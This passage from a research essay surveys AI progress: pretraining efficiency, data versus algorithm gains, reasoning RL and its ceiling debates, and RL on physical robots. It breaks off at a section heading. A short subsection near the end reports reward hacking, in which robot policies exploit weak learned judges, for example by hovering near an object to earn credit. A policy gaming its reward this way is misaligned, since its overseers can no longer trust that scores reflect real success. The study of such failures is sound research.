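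Their share may even be too low. Forethought notes that the paper gives mixture of experts a constant twofold gain, although two scaling studies found that its advantage grows with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. A commenter on the summary by MIT FutureTech, where most of the paper's authors work, says that activating one-eighth of the network triples efficiency but also triples the number of tokens needed per active parameter.

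Some of the yearly software progress that statistical studies find in the record of released models is the ordinary benefit of larger training runs, and it would shrink if compute growth slowed. If developers had only trained larger transformers since 2017, without improving on the design, efficiency measured against an LSTM would still have risen. On the fits above, it would have risen 52% a year with compute growing 3.55-fold a year, and 12% a year at Nesov's slower 1.4-fold. Efficiency measured against the 2017 transformer would not have risen at all.

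### Whether small experiments can find large gains

Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the methods that save the most compute in large runs are unlikely to be easy to find in small ones. If they were, researchers could keep making discoveries after compute stopped growing. His argument draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which he wrote with a team at the University of Chicago.

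That study classifies a method as compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and as compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts in small runs but helps a lot in large ones. Its experiments used small versions of GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly makes attention run faster on a chip without changing the number of operations, so some of that gain may come from better use of the hardware. The study's compute-dependent group contains transformers, mixture of experts and sparse attention, which saves work by comparing each token with only some of the others.

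Josephson estimated that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain so far. He inferred that laboratories need large amounts of compute to develop and test the methods that matter most.

A commenter on Josephson's post replied that this doesn't follow. Transformers, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory that attention needs) all first appeared in papers whose largest runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Multi-query attention was also the only compute-dependent method the team tested, and it is meant to make a model cheaper to run, which their experiments didn't measure. The experiments therefore confirm that some methods help at small scale but provide little evidence about the compute-dependent ones.

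In Gundlach's reconstruction, the transformer already had a sevenfold advantage over the LSTM at the smallest scale, so a small laboratory could have noticed it. But the mistake in Kaplan's rule wasted almost no compute until training runs reached about 10²⁰ operations, and finding it required many expensive runs.

Frontier laboratories have also had mixed results when using small training runs to predict large ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that worked at small scale and failed at large scale. Josephson thinks that medium-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, are enough to identify most of the promising methods. He thinks this gives companies with a lot of compute an advantage, since few others can afford such experiments.

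But a company whose compute had merely stopped growing could still run them. On Nesov's figures, the largest systems of 2026 can perform 4 × 10²⁷ operations in one training run, enough for 400 million experiments of 10¹⁹ operations each. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, likewise concluded that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. The commenter on Josephson's post guessed that human researchers would make progress about half as fast with a fifth of the compute. A plateau is much milder than a very tight cap or a cut to a fifth, although it would prevent a laboratory from discovering methods that work only in runs larger than any it has tried.

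### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has produced larger gains than new algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of models, which is built and trained in almost the same way as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, which is much closer to what benchmarks test.

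Millidge based this mostly on experience in the field and proposed checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) later did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with public datasets from the same years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

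Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the newest recipe and newest data together improved efficiency only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), which is again well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two.

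These results fit Gundlach's better than they seem to. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the largest algorithmic change. Both studies find that later changes saved little compute in small models. Patel and Han think this understates the value of the later changes, because many of them, such as methods that keep training stable, mainly make it possible to train larger models.

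The gain from data may also shrink with scale. Careful selection helps a small model a lot because it can absorb only a limited amount of text, while a large model has room for lower-quality text and needs more text overall. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful once compute was high enough. If that holds at the frontier, the 12-fold gain from data would be an overestimate for the largest models, while the 3.7-fold gain from recipes may be an underestimate.

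The data account is the more hopeful of the two if hardware stalls, because a developer can improve a dataset without a larger training run. Ho thinks it also better explains why models improved in 2025 even though training compute hardly grew. Patel and Han add that AI researchers could speed up dataset improvement, since much of it consists of trying a way to select data and checking the result.

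This source of progress also has limits. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. New data cost money. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and guessed that such spending was growing about as fast as spending on compute. A developer with a flat budget could not sustain that growth. Generating synthetic data requires chips to run other models.

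#### Byrnes on what else the estimates include

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that there was ever a steady stream of new algorithms. He estimates that, excluding the transformer itself, changes to the core method such as better optimizers and mixture of experts have improved training efficiency by at most about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He lists separately better data, methods for handling longer texts, and programs that make fuller use of chips, along with changes such as reasoning training that he thinks can't be measured as efficiency gains.

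As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations a model needs. Together they give a 40-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result and well below the usual estimates.

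Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and commenters challenged his figures. One listed more than a dozen methods used by DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Gundlach's experiments did not include, among them the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credited with a roughly twofold gain. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only innovations up to 2023.

The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021 that used about a tenth of the compute of two open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. The commenter found no algorithm in Gopher's published description that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Outsiders can't settle such disputes without retraining the models.

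### Two readings of the same result

If most past gains came from two changes that help only as training runs grow, software improvements will probably contribute less than expected once that growth slows. Commenters on MIT FutureTech's summary drew this conclusion, and one expected improving software alone to give disappointing results. The other innovations are small, and their gains overlap. Forethought adds that a limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than policymakers would expect if they assumed a steady threefold gain each year.

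Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if two changes produced nine-tenths of the progress, nobody knows what a third might do. Suppose, for illustration, that someone finds a method whose scaling law is steeper than the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's is steeper than the LSTM's, and that it breaks even with the transformer at 10²⁰ operations. In the training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations that Nesov projects for 2028, the method would be equivalent to having about 700 times as much compute. Hardware growing 1.4-fold a year would take almost 20 years to provide the same gain. Developers would get all of it on chips they already owned, so a large stock of compute would be an advantage even if it had stopped growing.

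Two changes in eleven years give little basis for judging the odds. Only one was a new architecture, and the other corrected a mistake in how developers divided their compute. Forethought thinks the evidence could support either reading, because each new scale of compute may make different methods worthwhile, and past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain at scales that researchers have only just reached.

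The past may also be a poor guide because, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, a lasting limit on compute might lead developers to methods that make better use of small runs. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, already rewards such methods. Programmers compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the least time. A commenter on Byrnes's post reported that records after about the twelfth brought smaller proportional improvements, but that improvement continued at a consistent, slower rate. Because the contest measures time, its records reflect both methods that need fewer operations and code that runs faster on the same chips.

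## Whether reasoning training is a new method or more compute

The experiments on transformers and datasets cover pretraining but not reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Reasoning training raised scores in mathematics and science with little extra training compute, so it is a good candidate for software progress that could continue if hardware growth slows. In 2025, however, pessimists argued that this was a one-off gain and that further gains would take enormous amounts of compute.

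### How reasoning training works

A common version, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used 16 per problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
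4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive result more likely, and those in solutions with a negative result less likely.

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But if all 16 solutions fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct solution only 1.6% of the time. The method therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

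Reasoning training also uses a lot of compute to generate solutions. The runs by Cheng and colleagues were small by industry standards, but each generated about 1.6 million solutions of up to 16,384 tokens over 200 rounds of 512 problems.

### The case that the base model already had the ability

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov suggested that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. One piece of evidence was an experiment in which researchers trained ordinary models to imitate just 1,000 worked solutions. The models then did about as well as comparable ones trained with RL. A thousand examples seem too few to teach much mathematics, so the models probably already had the ability.

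Nesov's other evidence was *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University. The paper compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after training it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none.

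| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it tries often enough. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one test they trained Qwen2.5-7B for increasing numbers of steps and tested it on competition problems absent from the training set:

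| RL steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

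More training moved the crossing point to fewer attempts. Nesov concluded from such results that the base model's score at that point might remain an upper limit even for a much more heavily trained model. For many important tasks, that limit would be too low to be useful.

The Tsinghua data better support a weaker claim, that short training left the range of solvable problems about the same and the clear losses came with longer training. When the researchers compared six RL algorithms, all six trained models slightly outscored the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, an easier benchmark (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). On the harder problems, three of the six matched or beat it. Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested that more scale, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might get past the limit.

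### Later tests of the ceiling

Experiments from 2026 show that the effect varies with the task and the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Usually, and especially in mathematics, it did better than the base model on one attempt and worse on 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the effect on a programming benchmark.

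The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, yet 12.7% of its responses followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used a binary search. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 responses are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 4% of the time would be missing from about half of such samples.

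*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more direct check in mathematics, using a small Qwen model and 120 AIME problems. RL raised the model's success rate on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. Replacing only about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain.

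At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training alone had not increased the share solved. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL creates new lines of reasoning. It does suggest that the trained model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own score at 256 attempts.

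Those choices were hard to imitate. Starting every solution with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. But a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at certain points, to make the model check its work, cut the success rate to 4.5%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", but apparently at better points.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, arguing that RL improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will solve the problem about once in three attempts. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes the trained model can do something new.

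Whether reasoning training creates new abilities is less important for the question of hardware, because a model that needs three attempts instead of 27,000 saves a great deal of compute either way. Outside a benchmark, users also often can't tell which of the 27,000 solutions is correct.

These experiments can't establish the ceiling for the best models because they used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training. Longer training may have a different effect. An earlier project, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

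### How much compute the method was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for OpenAI's models and uses it to find the compute that corresponds to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across several benchmarks and model pairs, the estimated multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

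Scores on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, give a similar result. Epoch AI puts the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.8 and o1, released a month later, at 142.3. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, the difference is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in effective compute. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives only about a threefold increase.

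The gain was also uneven. Reasoning models did better on about nine-tenths of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but hardly improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. This training works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and benchmarks tend to be made of such tasks, so they probably overstate its value for ordinary work.

#### Better training or longer answers

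Part of the gain from reasoning training comes from longer answers, which use more compute every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI tried to separate this part by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally.

That split is probably too generous to training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Comparing the two at equal length leaves much less for training to explain:

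| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

By this estimate, longer answers account for 63–92% of the improvement. But training also contributed to that share by teaching the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, so no division of the gains between method and compute is entirely fair.

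#### The acceleration in 2024

Progress across the industry also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Reasoning training is an obvious explanation, but o1-preview came out in September 2024, just after the 90% interval for the turning point ends in August. Something else may have contributed, or the estimated turning point may be too early, since it is based on only 17 record-setting models. Epoch AI also didn't test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as two straight lines. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a date that fits reasoning training better.

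### What more reinforcement learning buys

A separate pessimistic argument is that the first gain was real but the next ones will take a great deal of compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 seem to show that 100 times as much thinking raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. The chart for o3, the next model, shows about the same slope.

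Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because RL was a tiny part of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. But once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute by July 2025.

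A hardware slowdown would delay gains from reasoning training. If the o1 trend held, the 5.5-fold increase in compute would add perhaps 16 points on the AIME. With training compute growing 3.55-fold a year, a developer could reach that increase in about 16 months, but it would take five years at Nesov's slower rate of 1.4-fold.

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns more carefully in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

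R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a developer who uses three times C_mid gets 90% of the possible gain, and one who uses ten times C_mid gets 99%. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling.

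The ScaleRL experiments show that better methods can raise a model's performance ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup. Changing the formula that turns rewards into updates also helped. Several other popular techniques mainly got the model to the same ceiling sooner. The final ScaleRL recipe combined existing methods and had a higher ceiling than the tested recipes from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others.

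But some ways of raising the ceiling need more compute. Allowing solutions of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved the final results. A larger model surpassed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute, not counting the compute used to pretrain it. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods which looked better in small runs did worse in large ones, as others had found for pretraining.

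The curves are fairly good at predicting a single run. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched its results at 100,000. The curves are less reliable across subjects. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to their runs, then trained with nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable within the original range. Beyond it, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were worse for programming and planning than for mathematics.

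### One-time gains and continuing costs

The discovery of reasoning training was a one-time gain. Epoch AI estimates that the gain was tenfold, which hardware improving 1.4-fold a year would take almost seven years to provide. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, other companies could adopt it on chips they already had. Progress beyond that initial gain depends on better training recipes or larger runs.

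Developers also have to repeat the training for each new base model, and finding a better recipe takes many experiments. In the ScaleRL project, the largest run used only about a quarter of the total GPU-hours.

Longer answers take more computing every time a model is used. Epoch AI found that extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times as long. On a fixed stock of chips, a company that makes every answer ten times as long can serve only about a tenth as many requests. Better software could make up for this over time. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it cuts the cost of running open models to about a third each year. If that continues, it would offset a tenfold increase in cost in about two years, although developers would probably use some of the savings for even longer answers.

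### Forecasts that assume the method stays the same

Extending the ECI trend from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024 gives an expected best score of about 141 by November 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154. The difference corresponds to about an eightfold gain in effective compute, which a forecast based only on larger pretraining runs could not have included.

The pessimists of 2025 risked making a similar mistake with RL. They had good evidence that the next tenfold increase in RL compute might be the last cheap one, but that evidence came from the training recipes of the time. Better recipes can raise the ceiling on performance, as ScaleRL did. Growth in METR's time horizons had also not slowed by November 2026, though growing compute may explain part of that.

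Optimists can make the opposite mistake by assuming that software will sustain a rate of 15.5 points a year. If part of that rate came from a one-time gain, sustaining it without more compute would require another discovery of similar size every few years. Nesov expected the uncertainty about how well RL converts compute into new abilities to be mostly resolved by 2028, around when growth in training compute might slow.

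## Trials of reinforcement learning on physical robots

Training models to reason with RL depends on attempts that are quick and easy to repeat. A robot that took 30 seconds per attempt would need a year and a half of continuous work to match the 1.6 million solutions in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, and a person would often have to judge each result and put everything back. For years this made RL on physical robots impractical for most tasks. Since 2025, several groups have reported large gains from minutes, hours or days of practice. Their trials help show whether better methods can achieve more with the same amount of robot time.

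### Why practice was impractical

Robots can't practise faster than real time, and early methods needed a lot of practice. QT-Opt, a system Google researchers published in 2018, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At five seconds a grasp, that is about 800 hours of robot time for one skill.

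Rewards are also rare. In the precise tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, the hardest part alone takes 250 to 1,000 control steps, and the robot gets a reward only at the end, if it succeeds. A policy that starts with random movements would almost never plug in a cable, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Researchers often added rewards for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the object, but they had to write and tune these for each task. According to *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), early projects relied on carefully engineered rewards and resets, or on many robots learning in parallel.

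RL also requires a robot to try new movements, some of which can damage it or its surroundings. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a report from Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, describes two safeguards. The arm yields when it hits something unexpected. If the force at the wrist passes a limit, the robot stops and reverses its recent movements to pull away. Each stop ends the attempt, so training also teaches the robot to avoid using too much force.

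Someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt, which adds time. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, five minutes of practice on the hard part of a task took about 40 minutes in all. Published figures for robot time often leave out this extra time.

The newer trials mostly avoid random exploration by starting from a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on demonstrations. As in reasoning training, the model already succeeds some of the time, so the robot earns rewards from the beginning and moves fairly sensibly.

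### RECAP and learning from every attempt

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, introduced RECAP, a method for training an entire VLA on a robot's own attempts. They work at Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that also developed RL Token. An attempt that lasts 200 seconds contains 10,000 control steps but gets a single label, success or failure. RECAP estimates which of the movements helped:

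1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt. In some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
3. A program compares these predictions over time and labels each movement "positive" or "negative".
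4. The VLA trains on all the movements together with their labels. When the robot later does the task, the VLA always receives the "positive" label.

The label in step 3 depends on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Amin and colleagues compare moments 50 steps (one second) apart. If the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 500 to 430, the advantage is 500 − 430 − 50 = 20, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If it falls only to 470, the advantage is −20. They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's practice counts as positive. For folding T-shirts they lowered the share to 10%, because the policy was already reliable but slow. Human corrections always count as positive.

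This lets the VLA learn from failed attempts without copying them. It also makes the training similar to ordinary imitation learning, which is easier than most forms of RL to run on a model with billions of parameters.

Before the robot practised, Amin and colleagues applied steps 2 to 4 to tens of thousands of hours of stored demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Researchers call this offline RL because the policy learns from existing data without trying anything new. Amin and colleagues then trained the model on demonstrations of the target task, and the robot started practising with the resulting model.

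| Task | Time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts | Over 90% success after one round, 50% higher throughput after two |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, over 90% success |
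| Assemble a cardboard box | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 s | About 1,000 attempts, plus 658 with corrections | 97% success |

Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it rises with both speed and reliability. For the first four tasks, the table compares the final model with the same model before practice, which had already been trained with offline RL and demonstrations of the task. Older baselines without these steps did worse. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

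The researchers don't report robot hours. If every attempt had run to its time limit, practice would have taken about 33 hours for the T-shirts and shorts, 47 for espresso and 320 for the boxes.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, Amin and colleagues applied two established RL methods to the same practice data on T-shirts and shorts. One was advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the better movements more strongly than the others. The other was PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the model from before practice. This is good evidence that the method matters, but the other two methods started from a model without the offline RL pretraining, which may explain part of the difference.

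It is harder to tell how much the robot's own experience added. In the espresso task, half the practice attempts included expert corrections, and no baseline received as much extra human demonstration. The test with T-shirts and shorts gives clearer evidence because the robot practised without corrections. Amin and colleagues say the robot also learned without corrections in the collar test, but their appendix lists 658 attempts that included them.

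### Small controllers that learn in minutes

RECAP retrains a large model after each round of practice. RL Token instead freezes the VLA and trains only a small controller during practice, which is why Xu and colleagues got results so quickly on inserting an Ethernet plug and other precise tasks.

The controller needs a compact description of what the cameras show, so the researchers add a network that compresses the VLA's internal features into a single vector, the RL token. They train this network together with a decoder that reconstructs the original features from the vector, which forces the vector to keep most of the useful information. At this stage they also adapt the VLA to the task with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. They then freeze these networks and start practice. The controller and its critic can be as small as two layers of 256 units each.

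The method also makes rewards easier to learn from. The controller chooses ten movements at a time, which turns 1,000 control steps into 100 decisions. It handles only the hardest part of the task, usually 5 to 20 seconds out of 30 to 120, while the VLA does the rest. During training, a person decides when to switch between them. The controller sees the movements the VLA proposes, but the program hides these in half of the training examples so the controller can't simply copy them.

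Xu and colleagues tested a robot on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Practice made the robot up to three times as fast in the hardest part of a task and raised success on the screw task from 20% to 65%. The robot also improved at the full screw and zip tie tasks, although it failed more often at these because errors in the earlier steps added up.

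The RL Token paper compares its method with others only on the Ethernet task, using the same amount of data for each. DAgger, which imitates human corrections, succeeded about as often as RL Token but was much slower. The same was true of DSRL, which uses RL to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements.

Another method, HIL-SERL, failed to learn the task, but the test was probably unfair. HIL-SERL was designed for a robot that acts 10 times a second within a limited space. Xu and colleagues ran it at 50 times a second without that limit, and they acknowledge both differences in an appendix.

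#### Perfect scores after 19 minutes

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports even faster learning with a method that keeps training the VLA during practice. The VLA proposes eight short sequences of movements, and a small network makes a limited edit to each. A critic scores all sixteen sequences, original and edited, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. A person can take over to correct mistakes and does so less as the robot improves.

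The researchers, who work at Stanford, tried eight tasks, including flipping a plastic egg with a spatula, hanging string lights and hitting a pool ball into a pocket. After 14 to 35 minutes of practice per task, 19.1 on average, the robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts at each one. Other methods did much worse:

| Method | Tasks tested | Average successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 10–40 demonstrations | 8 | 20.5 |
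| HG-DAgger (imitation with human corrections) | 8 | 22.1 |
| DSRL | 4 | 19 |
| HIL-SERL (RL without a pretrained VLA) | 4 | 5.5 |
| EXPO-FT | 8 | 30 |

The most useful comparison is with HG-DAgger, which used the same VLA, demonstrations and human corrections, but no reward. The comparison suggests that RL improved reliability as well as speed. In the pool task, the robot succeeded 14 times when it imitated corrections, down from 23 with imitation alone.

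Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability. A robot with a true failure rate of 9% on a task would still succeed 30 times in a row about 6% of the time. The robot succeeded in all 240 trials across the eight tasks, so its average failure rate is unlikely to be much above 1%.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using the egg task, picking up a cube, or both. The robot still reached 30 out of 30 either without human corrections or with a VLA that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, but it needed more practice in each case. Pretraining therefore mainly saved robot time on these fairly simple tasks.

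In the EXPO-FT trials, freezing the vision-language-action model (VLA) kept the robot from reaching a perfect score within the same amount of practice. EXPO-FT ran on two Nvidia H200 chips. RL Token worked with a frozen VLA, so whether freezing is worthwhile probably depends on the task and the available computing power.

### Learned judges of success

RECAP and RL Token need a person to label each attempt. Dong and colleagues instead wrote a rule for each task. One rule counted candy-coloured pixels in the camera image to check that the robot had scooped up the candy and dropped it in the right place. Such rules take little computing, but someone has to write and test one for every new task. A learned reward model can judge many tasks from video and a written instruction.

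Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model, called VLAC. It compares two images and estimates how much closer the second is to completing the task. They trained it on more than 3,000 hours of video of people and about 1,200 hours of robot data. The order of the frames supplies the labels:

progress = time between the frames ÷ time from the first frame to the end

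In a ten-second video, going from second 4 to second 7 covers three of the six remaining seconds, so it is labeled as 50% progress. Reversing the two frames gives a negative label, and pairing them with the wrong instruction gives zero. These labels assume that the task advances steadily in a successful video, which is only roughly true, but nobody has to write them by hand.

Robots trained with rewards from VLAC went from about 30% to 90% success on four real tasks within 200 attempts. Human guidance made learning about 50% more efficient and raised the final success rate to as much as 100%.

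Schroeder and colleagues set a harder test for their reward model, SOLE-R1, in which the robot starts with random movements and gets no demonstrations or success labels. SOLE-R1 takes the video as input and produces a short explanation of what has changed and a progress score between −100 and 100. Across 40 tasks, most of them simulated, robots reached at least 50% success on 24. When general-purpose models replaced SOLE-R1, robots reached that level on only 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

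VLAC produced almost no success in this test. This is consistent with the results of Zhai and colleagues, whose robots already succeeded about 30% of the time before practice. A reward model may be able to improve a working policy but not teach a robot from scratch.

#### How robots exploit a weak judge

A policy in training tends to exploit scoring mistakes that earn it a reward, which researchers call reward hacking. If a judge counts a gripper near an object as having grasped it, the robot learns to hover near the object. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by cause. With GPT-5 as the judge, 42% of failures came mainly from false detections of success, compared with 9% for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as first contact with an object, so the robot got no reward for real progress.

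Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues removed the realistic failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data and kept only successful videos, some of them partly reversed.

The comparison used the same learning algorithm and random start for every reward model, so SOLE-R1's advantage comes from the model itself. But that model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 million written explanations, and robots could learn more tasks from its rewards when its training data covered a wider variety of tasks. Learned rewards thus replace some human work with data and computing. The evidence from physical robots is also limited to six tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking up a can, with one training run each.

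### A claim that reliability needs only robot time

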